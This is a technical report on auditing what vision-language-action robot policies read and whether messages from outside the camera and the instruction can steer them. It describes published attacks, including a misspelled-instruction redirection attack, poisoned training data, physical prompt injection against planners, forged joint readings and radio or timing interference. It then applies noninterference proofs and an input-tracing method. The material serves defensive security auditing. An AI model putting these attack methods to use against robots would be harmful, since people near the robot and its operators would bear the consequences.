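# Can commands from outside the camera and the instruction reach a vision-language-action robot policy? How to audit its inputs

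## What a vision-language-action policy reads, and what counts as an outside command

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5 are well-known examples. They typically do simple tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. They are appealing because one network can do many such tasks and follow instructions in ordinary English.

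People often describe a vision-language-action policy as acting on images and text alone. If that were literally true, a network message, a sound, an edited settings file or a stray data field could affect the robot only if it ended up in the images or text the policy receives. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a whole deployed policy. There are studies of individual routes and an argument about where information can flow, and both depend on knowing exactly what the policy reads.

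### One control cycle

SmolVLA is a small open model of about 450 million parameters from Hugging Face and partners. It is a convenient example because the paper *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the model runs.

At the start of each cycle, a vision encoder turns each camera image into 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers that the network processes like words. The instruction becomes text tokens. The robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper opening, are called the proprioceptive state, and a small linear layer turns them into one more token. All the tokens then go through the language model in a single sequence. The language model's output guides a second, smaller network, the action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions (50 in SmolVLA).

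The controller then executes some or all of the chunk, depending on what the people running the robot choose. In their real-robot tests, Shukor and colleagues ran all 50 actions before taking new pictures, but in simulation they took new pictures after every action. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) executed 10 of every 50 actions with SmolVLA, 5 of every 10 with π0.5, and one action at a time with OpenVLA. The arm may also not carry out a chunk exactly. *ExecGap* (2026) separates commanded from executed motion because the controller and the arm's physical limits can weaken or redirect a command on its way to the joints.

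Then new images arrive and the cycle repeats. The policy receives the same instruction in every cycle until the task ends, so one altered word can affect every chunk, whereas a single corrupted image directly affects only the chunk the policy computes from it.

Shukor and colleagues also describe a faster arrangement that splits the work between two programs. A client on the robot plays actions from a queue. When the queue runs low, the client sends fresh observations to a policy server, which may be remote, and receives a new chunk of actions over the network. To save calls, the client compares joint readings and drops any observation in which the arm has hardly moved, unless the queue is empty. The joint angles therefore help decide whether the policy gets a new image, which the phrase "images and text" leaves out.

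### The short formula and the longer lists

The textbook form of a VLA policy is A = f(I, l), where I stands for the images, l for the instruction and A for the resulting action. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on these models, uses essentially this formula, with one encoder for the picture and one for the text. Taken as mathematics it is a strong claim. Two moments with the same images and the same instruction must yield the same action, whatever else differs in the room, on the network or inside the robot. (For a model that starts from random noise, read "the same spread of possible actions".)

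Papers that specify a particular policy's inputs tend to list more than images and an instruction. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026), which tests poisoned training data on a real arm, gives SmolVLA two colour images, a prompt and six joint values. In *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against adversarial patches, the policy takes an external image, a wrist image, the proprioceptive state and an instruction. Some papers give both a shorter and a longer list. The overview sentence in *SmolVLA* mentions only images and an instruction, but the diagram on its first page includes the robot's state as a third input. *World Pilot* (2026) introduces policies as conditioned on vision and language, then adds "an optional proprioceptive state" in the next sentence. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual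 Manipulation* (2026) also includes the state as optional in its definition.

*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent VLA models "almost universally" take robot state as input, though they feed it in at different places.

| Description | Images | Text | Robot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Alignment Fails*, general formula | one visual observation | instruction | none |
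| Bühler and Schutera, SmolVLA | overhead and wrist cameras | prompt | six joint values |
| Lu and colleagues, general formula | external and wrist cameras | instruction | proprioceptive state |
| Zhao and colleagues, π0.5 with state in the prompt | two external cameras and a wrist camera | instruction plus about 66 tokens of state | 16 numbers, written into the text |

π0.5's software rounds each body reading to one of 256 levels and writes the result into the prompt, next to the user's sentence. An auditor who records the "text input" of such a policy will find text that no user typed, and anyone who can falsify the readings can alter part of the prompt. They would have difficulty inserting a sentence this way, because only numbers on a fixed scale get through.

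So an auditor has to check the claim "only images and text" for each policy, examining both the formula in the paper and the software around the network.

### LIBERO, and whether the extra input matters

Most of the relevant experiments run in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), a dissertation, counts 130 tasks in the benchmark, all with demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm remotely. Attack and robustness studies usually use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. Every task in the Spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's starting position varies. The Object suite changes the object to pick up, the Goal suite keeps the scene and changes the goal, and the Long suite has longer tasks.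 A built-in checker determines success from the state of the scene, for instance whether the bowl is on the plate.

The LIBERO benchmark uses a simulated Franka Panda arm. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 93 to 98 per cent for the best open models, though two of the nine models in its table, MolmoAct and NORA, score near 84. Such high scores make the benchmark useful for attack research, because a failure under attack stands out. But the standard simulator has no microphone, operator login or remote policy server unless experimenters add them, so we can learn about a policy and its inputs from a LIBERO result, but not much about the rest of an installation.

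The evidence conflicts on whether the robot-state input affects behaviour. In ordinary use, the state helps only a little. Zhao and colleagues, working with π0.5 in a different simulator, measured 54.6 per cent success on 45 kitchen tasks without it. Five ways of adding it raised success by between 1.1 and 3.1 points, and only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cui and colleagues added random noise to the hand position reported to the policy. Average success over eight models was 0.931 with the noise and 0.932 without. NORA and MolmoAct each scored the same to three decimals in both conditions, as one would expect of policies that do not read that input.

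*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Noise on the reported hand pose left its seven models with, on average, 39 per cent of their normal success rate. Withholding the state in the most severe setting cut OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, to 7 per cent of its normal rate. Four other models did about as well in that setting as in the mildest one, or slightly better, though not necessarily as well as normal. CogACT, one of the four, kept about 71 per cent of its normal rate, averaged over the three settings. When Cui and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, it kept a success rate of 0.970 on the Spatial suite even with the reported pose fully corrupted. The two teams used different disturbances and different wrapper code. Either might explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. The safe assumption for an audit is that published sensitivity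 figures do not transfer, and that each checkpoint has to be measured in the software it runs with.

Cui and colleagues also put the same kind of noise into the controller's estimate of the arm's position instead of the policy's copy. At two centimetres of error, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 0.960 to 0.470. The place of entry matters because the controller and the policy both use the arm's position, and an attacker who can write to one may have no access to the other.

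### Commands, pathways and converters

Putting random noise in an input field can show that the field affects the policy's behavior, but not that someone could use it to steer the robot. Showing that is harder and requires defining some terms.

The declared inputs of a VLA policy are those listed in its description, namely the camera images and the text instruction. An undeclared input is data that the deployed policy reads but its description omits. Under the short formula, the joint values in SmolVLA are an example. An outside command is a message with attacker-chosen content, sent by a route other than the camera view or the instruction to make the robot do a chosen thing. Its pathway is the chain of software, hardware or physical steps by which it could affect the robot's action.

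Some pathways run through a converter, a component that turns another signal into an image or an instruction before the policy runs. A speech recogniser, for example, turns an attacker's sound into text that the policy receives. Text recognition can work similarly, as in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), where a printed sign becomes data for a robot run by a language model. An outside message can reach the policy this way even when the formula A = f(I, l) holds exactly, because the converter has already turned the message into l.

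This report uses "side channel" to mean an unintended route into the system, whereas in cryptography and hardware security the term usually means an unintended leak out of one. *SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in Python code, uses the second sense and gives running time and power consumption as examples. Someone who works out a secret key by timing a program has exploited a side channel in this sense without commanding the system to do anything. Most papers found by searching for the term will be about leaks of this kind.

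A command also differs from disruption in that the content of the message selects the action. Suppose an attacker can send two different messages by the same route. If the robot puts the bowl on the plate after one and on the shelf after the other, the messages are commands. If the arm drops the bowl after both, the attacker can disrupt the robot, which may be dangerous, but has not shown control over which action it takes.

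Attack papers also draw this distinction, though not always in these words. *BadWAM* (2026), which studies models that predict future images along with actions, notes that an attacker who does not care about stealth may just maximise disruption. Bühler and Schutera demonstrated denial of service, in which the arm locked into one fixed position, and left substituting a whole different task to future work. Puthumanaillam and colleagues score every attacked run on whether the original task failed and whether the scene ended in the state the attacker had picked beforehand. For π0.5, the two figures are 98.4 and 98.1 per cent. If the second figure had been near zero, the same failure rate would have shown only sabotage.

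### A command that came in by the front door

The attack behind those figures is also a borderline case for this report. In the running example in Puthumanaillam and colleagues' paper, the instruction is to put the bowl on the stove, and the attacker adds one stray letter to "stove". A person would read it as a typo and carry on, but the robot puts the bowl on the plate.

The researchers searched for such prompts by trying many small alterations on the frozen policy. They watched where the runs ended up and kept the prompts that stayed close to the original wording and never mentioned the attacker's goal. Successful prompts differed from the original by 3.4 characters on average, and the attack worked in more than 90 per cent of cases on seven of the nine models. Those rates cover only episodes in which the policy could already do both tasks when asked plainly. The search also requires that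 the attacker can query the policy freely, which a locked-down installation might prevent.

The attack is probably easier because both destinations are familiar. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite, which include both putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on the plate. A policy fine-tuned on that suite has been trained on both tasks, so the misspelling only has to switch it from one learned routine to another. Puthumanaillam and colleagues traced the effect inside π0.5 to the misspelled destination word. When they restored the network's internal values for that word to normal, the first actions were no longer biased towards the plate. Restoring the values for ordinary words such as "put" had little effect.

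This is clearly a command, since the attacker chose where the bowl would go, but it is not an outside command, because it arrived as the instruction, a declared input. It would count as an outside command if someone had altered the sentence between the operator's screen and the policy, say by tampering with a network message. The policy would receive the same text and put the bowl on the same plate, but the attacker would have needed access to the network instead of the keyboard.

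### Who can write to it?

An auditor has to find out who can write to each thing that affects the action. This adapts an old idea from software security. Marquer and colleagues describe integrity as keeping untrusted users from tampering with sensitive data. They look for flows from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, where the program does something sensitive with it. On a robot, the sensitive operation is moving the arm.

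"Write" has a broad sense here. A visitor who holds a sign in front of the camera writes to the image. Someone who contributed poisoned data to a public training dataset may have written to the network's weights months before anyone installed the robot. A program that adds fields to the observation dictionary, the named bundle of data that the robot or simulator passes to the policy's code at each step, writes to the policy only if the code reads those fields.

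Most published threat models assume in advance which inputs an attacker can change. Puthumanaillam and colleagues let the attacker change only the instruction text. *BadWAM* lets the attacker change the camera data but not the instruction, the robot state or the model's parameters. These limits make for clean experiments, but on a working robot somebody has to verify them. For SmolVLA running on two machines, an audit has to include the cameras, the instruction text, the joint readings and the network link. Anyone who can alter an action chunk returned over that link can set the robot's actions without touching the policy's inputs.

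## Why a message that is not an input cannot change the action, and what this leaves open

Suppose an auditor has found everyone who can write to the cameras, the instruction, the joint readings and the network link, and the sender of a certain radio message is not among them. That message should then not affect what the policy does. The proof is worth writing out even though the conclusion seems obvious, because each step rests on an assumption about the installation, and an attacker needs only one of those assumptions to be false.

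### The argument for a single action

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a paper on adversarial patches, writes a policy's action as a function of five separate things: the camera images, the robot's body readings, the instruction, the network's weights and the random noise from which the policy starts. If X stands for everything the policy reads, here the first three, the formula becomes

A = f(X, θ, η)

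where A is the action chunk, θ (theta) the weights and η (eta) the noise. The outside message, M, does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose that θ stays fixed and that η comes from a random generator unconnected with M and X. Then M can make a difference to A only by first making a difference to X.

Information theory turns this into an inequality. The mutual information I(M;A) measures, in bits, how much someone could learn about the message by watching the action. (The I stands for information here, not images.) Imagine that the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between "drop the cup" and "hold the cup". If the arm's behaviour always reveals which message went out, I(M;A) is one bit. If watching the arm is no better than guessing, it is zero. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, puts a ceiling on it:

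I(M;A) ≤ I(M;X)

The proof is short. What X and A together reveal about M breaks down in two ways:

I(M;X,A) = I(M;X) + I(M;A|X) = I(M;A) + I(M;X|A)

The upright bar means "given". I(M;A|X) is zero because, once X is known, A depends only on the weights and the noise, and neither depends on M. I(M;X|A) cannot be negative, so I(M;A) ≤ I(M;X). If the policy's inputs are independent of the message, I(M;X) is zero, so I(M;A) is zero too.

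The inequality also holds when some of the message gets through, but the number of bits is then a poor measure of the danger. Suppose a faulty component passes the attacker's coin-toss message into the instruction one time in a hundred and otherwise passes nothing. I(M;X) is then only a hundredth of a bit, but an attacker who sends the message a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting it through at least once.

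### From one action to a whole episode

A robot acts many times, and every action changes what the cameras see next, so it is not enough to prove that M has no effect on one action.

Let Sₜ be the complete state at step t: the objects on the table, the arm, the controller, and any actions waiting in a queue. The policy's inputs Xₜ come from Sₜ, the action Aₜ comes from Xₜ, and the next state Sₜ₊₁ comes from Sₜ and Aₜ. Each stage may add its own randomness. Let M be all the messages the attacker sends during the episode, chosen in advance. Assume that the starting state and the randomness are independent of M, and that M is not an input to any of the three stages.

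The proof is by induction. At the start, the history consists only of the starting state, which is independent of M by assumption. Suppose the history up to step t is independent of M. The next inputs, action and state depend only on that history and fresh randomness, so the history up to step t + 1 is also independent of M. Hence the full sequence of actions is independent of M, however long the episode runs. The induction has to cover the whole history because two actions can each be independent of M even when the pair, taken together, depends on it.

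The message must be chosen in advance because an attacker who watches the arm and sends "drop the cup" whenever the gripper starts to open will produce a strong association between message and action without causing the action. Mutual information cannot distinguish this association from causation. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean similarly argues that an earlier security model describes the sharing of information rather than its flow. He also warns that handling causes properly in such models is "very tricky".

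### Noninterference

An older formulation of the claim, from computer science, avoids this problem by comparing two runs that differ only in the message. Goguen and Meseguer called it noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They model a system as a machine with users, commands, internal states and outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Formally, if the first group's commands are deleted from any sequence of commands and the machine is run again, each member of the second group must receive the same output as before.

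On the robot, the first group is anyone who can transmit by radio, and the second is the gripper motor. The definition requires exact equality for every possible sequence, so a few successful tests cannot establish it. If the policy samples noise, both runs must use the same random seed.

Nobody can try every sequence. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a theorem that reduces the task to checks on single steps. It starts by deciding which states of the machine count as alike from the gripper's point of view. Three things must then hold:

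- In states that count as alike, the gripper receives the same output.
- If the same event happens in two such states, the resulting states also count as alike.
- A radio message leaves the machine in a state that counts as like the one before.

Together these guarantee noninterference for sequences of any length, and the proof is again by induction over steps. The third condition is the useful one for an auditor, who can check whether a message changes anything that could later affect the gripper, such as a stored setting, even if the arm does not move when the message arrives.

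All of this concerns a model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer say someone must also verify that the running code matches the design, down to its handling of interrupts and memory. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* adds that security properties tend to be lost when a design is refined step by step into a program, as is usual. So a proof about the formula in a robotics paper may not hold for the software on the robot. Goguen and Meseguer also leave out whatever users learn by means outside the modelled system. That omission may have been reasonable for a desktop computer in 1982, but a robot constantly interacts with the physical world.

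### One radio message, five failures

A robot arm is carrying a cup, with the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", when someone nearby transmits the words "drop the cup" by radio. In the simplest installation, no program receives the transmission, and the arm puts the cup on the shelf. This outcome can be changed in five ways, each of which breaks a different premise.

The first is to give the robot a voice interface. If an intercom plays the transmission aloud, the speech recogniser may write "drop the cup" into the instruction. The formula for A still holds, but X now depends on M and the ceiling is no longer zero. An operator who hears the words and types them in has the same effect. Goguen and Meseguer meant their definition to cover systems with manual components, so it applies here too. Radio energy can also disturb a camera's electronics, the subject of *Lightweight Detection of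 Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), but the attacker would need a signal shaped to alter the picture, not spoken words.

Most people who install a voice interface want sound to affect the robot, but only through the recogniser. Rushby discusses this sort of rule using the example of an encryption device. Message bodies must pass through the encryption, headers must go around it so that the network can read them, and nothing may cross by any other route. He notes that specifying what the permitted components should do is a separate problem. On the robot, that problem is whether the recogniser should accept a stranger's voice.

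Even without the voice interface, a network message can reach the policy if the robot's software stores the latest one in the observation dictionary as an "operator note" and the policy's code adds that note to the prompt. In that case, the theorem still holds for everything the policy reads, but the auditor has applied it to a list of inputs that omits the note. A message can also affect the action without its words being copied into the prompt. Marquer and colleagues distinguish direct information flow, in which one value passes into another, from indirect flow, in which a value decides which branch of a program runs. For example, if the code switches to a backup instruction whenever any message arrives, the message affects the action, but a search of the logged prompts for "drop the cup" finds nothing.

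The radio link may also carry software updates. A sender who gets the robot to accept a false update can install weights trained to let go of cups. The weights θ then depend on M, so the message can change the action without changing X. The update could have arrived weeks before the episode, so monitoring the network while the arm is carrying the cup would miss it. *FATCAT* (2026) describes a scenario without an update, in which an electromagnetic pulse beside the robot's processor corrupts the model in memory while the sensor inputs stay the same.

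In the fourth case, the gripper's controller accepts radio commands from anyone. The policy commands the gripper to stay closed, but a radio message opens it. For that control cycle I(M;A) is still zero, because A is what the policy commands, not what the arm does. Cars have had the same weakness. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) reviews demonstrations in which attackers with access to a car's internal network issued commands that overrode the driver. On the robot, the next camera image shows a cup on the floor. From then on the policy's inputs depend on the message, and the policy may send the arm down after the cup. The proof for the episode fails at the transition from one state to the next, because M now affects that transition.

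The remaining case is timing, where a message can affect the arm without anything interpreting its words. If the policy runs on a remote server, enough radio traffic can delay the images going out or the actions coming back. The network then computes the same function from a later picture, or the arm runs out of actions and waits. According to Ma and colleagues, delays can destabilise a networked control system even when every sensor value is correct. They also describe Chronos, an attack in which a program without special privileges disturbs the timing enough for drones and autonomous vehicles to lose control. "Drop the cup" and "hold the cup" would cause much the same delay, so this is disruption and not a command by the definition used earlier. An attacker who can choose when the delay happens has more control, and could make the gripper open at the wrong moment and release the cup beside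 the shelf.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the first boundary the attacker crosses and lists twelve entry points, which we can use to check whether these five cases leave anything out. Most of the entry points clearly fit one of the cases. For example, poisoned training data changes the weights, and forged joint readings are an undeclared input wherever the policy's description omits them. Middleware, the software that passes messages between the robot's programs, is harder to place because someone who controls it could rewrite or hold back an image, an instruction or an action. Tampering with a model's internal reasoning is also hard to place, and the simplest treatment is to count any intermediate text as an input to whatever part of the policy reads it.

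### Never received, ignored or refused

The policy never received the transmitted command, so if the arm still puts the cup on the shelf, that does not show that the policy resisted it. In the simplest installation, an urgent warning that someone's hand is in the way would also have had no effect.

Text that does reach this kind of model can have a large effect on it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues changed only the instruction, which altered both the robot's actions and the situations in which it chose later ones. *SABER* (2026) reports that small edits to instructions, chosen by a trained attacker model without access to the policy's internals, caused failed tasks, longer action sequences and more constraint violations. Neither result is about radio messages, but they do show that an unread message is harmless because of where it arrives, and that we should not expect the model to be unaffected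 by the same words in its prompt.

A policy can also receive text and make little use of it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies after replacing a noun in the instruction, or replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence, and scored them on the original task. How much this lowered their scores varied from task to task. For two of the policies, replacing the noun lowered scores most on LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. Where the scene leaves only one plausible task, a policy might perform it correctly regardless of the text. An auditor who injected "drop the cup" in such a scene and saw no effect could easily conclude that the policy had recognized a bad command and rejected it, when it was only making little use of text.

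Refusal is a different case, and it is easier to recognise in models that write out their reasoning. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) placed written commands in a robot's workspace and ran 5,670 trials with three vision-language models, all since superseded, as planners. The attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When attacks failed, Gemini tended to reason explicitly about the text and reject it, whereas GPT-4o tended not to notice it. A larger sign or a better camera might therefore remove GPT-4o's protection but not Gemini's.

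The distinction matters when someone modifies the robot. Any learned resistance is in the weights, so it goes with the model to a new installation. Structural immunity depends on the wiring and code around the model, and adding a microphone can remove it without changing the model or its benchmark scores.

### Is the flaw in the model or in the robot?

Researchers disagree about where to look for security problems in robots like these. Ma and colleagues describe one camp that studies attacks on language models and another that studies sensors, controllers and motors.

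End-to-end policies, which go straight from images and text to movement, plausibly remove some of the weak points of a language-model planner. A robot run by such a planner may read signs, retrieved documents, conversation history, long-term memory and messages from other robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* added the attacker's text to the list of observations that the planner received. SmolVLA's only text input is a single instruction, so an attacker has fewer places to insert text. This is an inference from the lists of inputs, not a measured result, and it fails if a planner writes the policy's instructions.

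Having fewer places for text also has a drawback. A planner usually produces an explicit plan, which another program can check before the robot moves. Liu and colleagues point out that an end-to-end policy may have no plan in words, which can leave the action as the only place to enforce a limit.

The opposing view is that security is a property of the whole robot, regardless of the model's inputs. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, divide such a robot into seven components and place VLA models across two of them, planning and policy. The other five are perception, motion control, physical execution, middleware and outside infrastructure such as cloud services. Attackers have long known how to exploit these five without touching a model. Ma and colleagues cite false satellite signals that lead drones off course and sound waves that make a gyroscope register false motion.

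Starting from the whole robot is more useful for analyzing outside commands, because four of the five failures above can occur without any change to the policy's weights. Training the policy to refuse harmful instructions might help with the voice interface, but it would not stop a gripper from accepting commands by radio.

Ma and colleagues take neither side. They argue that many failures come from the way reasoning, control and physics interact, and that the same action can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. For example, opening the gripper over the shelf completes the task, but opening it a second earlier breaks the cup. A filter that only checks whether "open gripper" is a permitted action would allow both.

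Published research on attacks and defences rarely covers middleware, networks or external services. Only six of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026 involve them, as do only two of 61 defence records. Half of the attack records involve perception and half involve the action interface, with some overlap. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure researchers' attention, not the risk in deployed robots.

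## Listing everything the deployed policy reads

To show that a message cannot affect the policy, an auditor needs a complete list of what the policy reads. It is better to start from the line of code that runs the network than from a paper's description, since some papers leave out even the robot's joint readings. Hardware faults aside, anything that affects the network's output must enter at that line or already be stored inside the network.

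### Working backwards from the network call

The auditor pauses the program at that line and records the name, shape and type of every tensor (array of numbers) that goes in. The auditor then traces each tensor back through the code to the sources that the program did not compute. These might be sensors, network messages, files, constants in the code, clocks or random-number generators. Along the way, the auditor notes every change to the data. If the code chooses between two sources, the auditor also traces the value that decides the choice. Finally, the auditor lists everyone who can write to each source.

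Working forwards from the sensors is less reliable than working backwards from the policy. A robot's computer holds a lot of data that the policy never uses, and a forward search finds only the sources that someone thought to check.

π0.5's prompt, which combines the instruction with the robot's body readings, shows what a trace can turn up. At the network call it is a single tensor of token numbers. One step back, it is a string in which the published code has replaced the instruction's underscores and line breaks with spaces. Before the code sorts the body readings into their 256 bins, an earlier step normalises them to fit a scale from −1 to 1. That step uses stored statistics, which may sit in a file of their own. So this one tensor has at least three sources: whoever supplies the instruction, the sensors in the arm, and the statistics file. Someone who edits the file can change the numbers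 in the prompt without touching the arm.

A reading above the scale goes into the highest bin, number 255, but a reading below it gets the number −1, which is not one of the 256 bins. An auditor who tests only ordinary poses might never see the −1.

Another implementation of the same policy may treat the same data differently. According to Stanford's *mstar.model.pi05.components.tokenization*, a documentation page for one such implementation, the software maps each binned body reading directly to a token number from the language model's vocabulary. The readings would then never appear in the prompt as text, so an auditor who logged only the prompt string would miss them. Logging the token numbers that reach the network is safer.

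An input's name doesn't reliably identify its source either. π0.5's preprocessing can include a step that renames inputs using a list of old and new names in a settings file. Editing that list could feed a different image into the wrist camera's slot without any change to the code.

### An input table for one arm

The main example is the simulated Franka Panda arm in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 tasks, most of which require the robot to remember something it can no longer see. The team also trained π0.5 on 14 of the tasks as a reference, and the table lists what reaches the network in that setup. The last two columns are inferences from how the setup works, not findings in the paper.

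| Input | Source and shape | Changes on the way | Who can write to it in simulation | Who else could on a physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead image | fixed camera, 128 × 128 pixels, colour | enlarged to 224 × 224 | simulator and wrapper code | anyone who can alter the scene, the camera, its driver or its cable |
| Wrist image | camera on the wrist, same size | enlarged to 224 × 224 | simulator and wrapper code | the same people |
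| Body readings | seven numbers: hand position (metres), hand orientation (radians), gripper opening (metres) | computed from joint readings, binned, written into the prompt | simulator and wrapper code | anyone who can alter the joint sensors, calibration or messages |
| Instruction | one string stored for the dataset | combined with body readings, split into tokens | whoever edits the evaluation code | operator, speech recogniser, planning software |
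| Starting noise | random-number generator | none | whoever sets the seed | the same people |
| Two diagnostic fields | hidden simulator state | none; the reference code never reads them | innermost wrapper | any program that adds fields to the dictionary |

The last row belongs in the table even though its two fields do not reach this network. If someone replaces the evaluation code, the next auditor can see from the table that those fields need checking.

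The instruction was easy to overlook in this benchmark because it is not in the observation dictionary. The simulator returns it separately, with the reward and a success flag. The instruction is a single string on most tasks, but a list of strings on tasks that ask the robot to rotate something to a given angle. Code written for the list takes the first element, which is only the first letter when applied to a single string. The policy would then receive "O" instead of "Observe the colour of the cube", possibly without crashing. This is a good reason to record each input's type as well as its name.

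Units matter for the same reason. The benchmark stores body readings in metres and radians but actions on a scale from −1 to 1. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that if a program rescales one to match the other, the policy will train without errors but act on the wrong scale.

### Two extra fields and a leaked answer

The benchmark's observation dictionary has four entries, but a policy needs only two: the pair of camera images and the body readings. The other two are diagnostic fields containing simulation information that the robot is not supposed to have, and on six tasks one of these fields contains the answer.

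Three of the six tasks are versions of a shell game, and the field holds the target colour. In the other three, the robot watches a sequence of shapes and later has to trace them, and the field holds the sequence. The simulator sets the value at the start of each episode and repeats it at every step, even after the robot is meant to have lost sight of the cue. A policy that takes in the whole dictionary can read the answer from the field instead of remembering it.

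The leak came from how the benchmark builds its observations. The simulator's raw output passes through several wrappers, layers of code that each modify the data. The innermost wrapper adds the two diagnostic fields on every task, and users cannot switch this off. An older wrapper, used for reinforcement learning training, removes both fields before the images reach a policy. The newer wrappers for VLA policies do not remove them, so the fields stay in the observations.

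Spot checks could easily have missed this. A task that does not define a diagnostic value gets the placeholder 4242424242, and an auditor who looked at one of those tasks might conclude that the field was empty. The benchmark also uses 4242424242 as the starting seed for its evaluations, so a code search for that number returns two unrelated uses. Cherepanov and colleagues found real values in the leaking field on ten tasks. They do not count four of these as leaks, because the field holds a target angle that the instruction already states.

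Deleting both diagnostic fields before the observation reaches the policy fixes this. If a policy received the full dictionary, its scores on the six tasks cannot be corrected afterwards, because a success from looking up the answer looks the same as a success from remembering it. Cherepanov and colleagues say to discard those scores.

How much a policy would gain from the leak is unclear, but there is plenty of room for improvement. The π0.5 reference policy received only current images and body readings. On seven tasks in which the robot chooses among a few candidates, it succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes, close to the 35.3 expected from handling the objects well and guessing. On one of these tasks, a shell game affected by the leak, it scored 35 per cent with three options, whereas a policy that could read the target colour would not have to guess.

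This is a benchmark leak rather than an attack, because the benchmark's own code put the value there, the value was correct, and nobody was trying to steer the robot. The released demonstrations contain neither field, so a policy trained only on them would not have learned to use the answer. The risk is to policies that learn or run directly in the simulator. The case matters for security because ordinary wrapper code gave policies access to data that the policies' descriptions omit. If a policy on a working robot had learned to rely on a field like this, an outsider who could write to the field could use it to send a command.

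### Passing named fields or removing bad ones

Developers can stop unwanted fields by removing the ones known to cause trouble, as in the recommended fix, or by passing on only the fields the policy is supposed to have. The π0.5 reference code did the second. It read the camera images and body readings by name and took its instruction from a separate string, so neither diagnostic field reached the network.

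Passing only named fields to the policy is usually better than filtering out unwanted ones. If a developer later adds a third diagnostic field, a filter that removes the first two will let it through, but code that passes only three named inputs will not. The filter also has to be repeated on every route to the policy. The benchmark's developers had written one for reinforcement learning, but the VLA route still lacked it.

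The main drawback is that someone has to update the list whenever the policy gains a legitimate input. Until they do, the policy won't receive data from a new sensor, even one meant to warn of a person nearby. A research team that changes its setup every day may therefore prefer to remove known bad fields instead. The extra maintenance seems worth it on a robot that works around people.

But a list of names controls only which fields get through, not what they contain. If a developer added the target colour to the body readings as an eighth number, the field would still have the right name. Checking that the field contains exactly seven numbers would catch this, but it wouldn't catch someone replacing one of the seven.

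Images have the same problem. The benchmark can draw debugging text on its inspection videos, including which cup hides the target. The policy's normal images do not contain this text, but if a developer fed the policy frames from the inspection video instead, it would receive the answer in a field correctly labelled as an image. The function that builds the wrappers turns the text on by default, while the evaluation program turns it off unless someone asks to save videos. The input table should therefore record which of the two image streams the policy receives.

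The filter should be the last step before the network call, because a later step could add data again. It should also stop with an error if a field is missing or has the wrong shape, since filling the gap with a default value creates another input.

### Inputs that are easy to miss

Default values are hard to notice because they are used only when an input is missing. One implementation of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, substitutes an empty prompt if it receives no text, and logs a warning the first time. The robot can then keep moving without an instruction. An attacker who can block the instruction but not change it could use this to alter the robot's behaviour, though with much less control than if they could write the instruction.

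Some code runs only after an error. Suppose a camera stops responding and the program loads the last good image from disk. That file has no effect on the robot in normal operation, so it will not appear in a log of ordinary runs. After a camera failure, however, anyone who can write to the file can choose the image the policy receives. To find such inputs, the auditor has to trace the branches that handle timeouts, missing data and failed checks, as well as the ones that run every day.

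A short description of a policy may also omit its image history. Cherepanov and colleagues report that, in their main configurations, OpenVLA uses one image at a time, Octo two, RT-1 six and RoboVLMs 16. If a policy keeps the last 16 images and adds one per call, a single corrupted image stays in its input for 16 calls. An auditor who compares only the current camera image with the current action could miss that an earlier image caused the action.

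Some policies carry a learned memory from one call to the next, which can matter even more. Cherepanov and colleagues cite results for μVLA, a related project of theirs that adds 64 memory tokens to OpenVLA-OFT. Average success rose from 42 to 84 per cent on the five tasks used in training, and from 7 to 23 per cent on 18 others. Such a memory belongs in the input table, with a note of when the software clears it. If it persists between tasks, the list of people who can write to it includes everyone who could influence the earlier task.

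Newer policies may have several more inputs. OpenTau, which publishes an open implementation of a later model called π0.7, describes a component that takes in video, a prompt and the robot's body readings over time. It can also take optional inputs, which are a subtask written by a planner, images of intermediate goals, and metadata. A trace of one call might include none of these optional inputs, so the auditor has to check every mode in which the robot can run.

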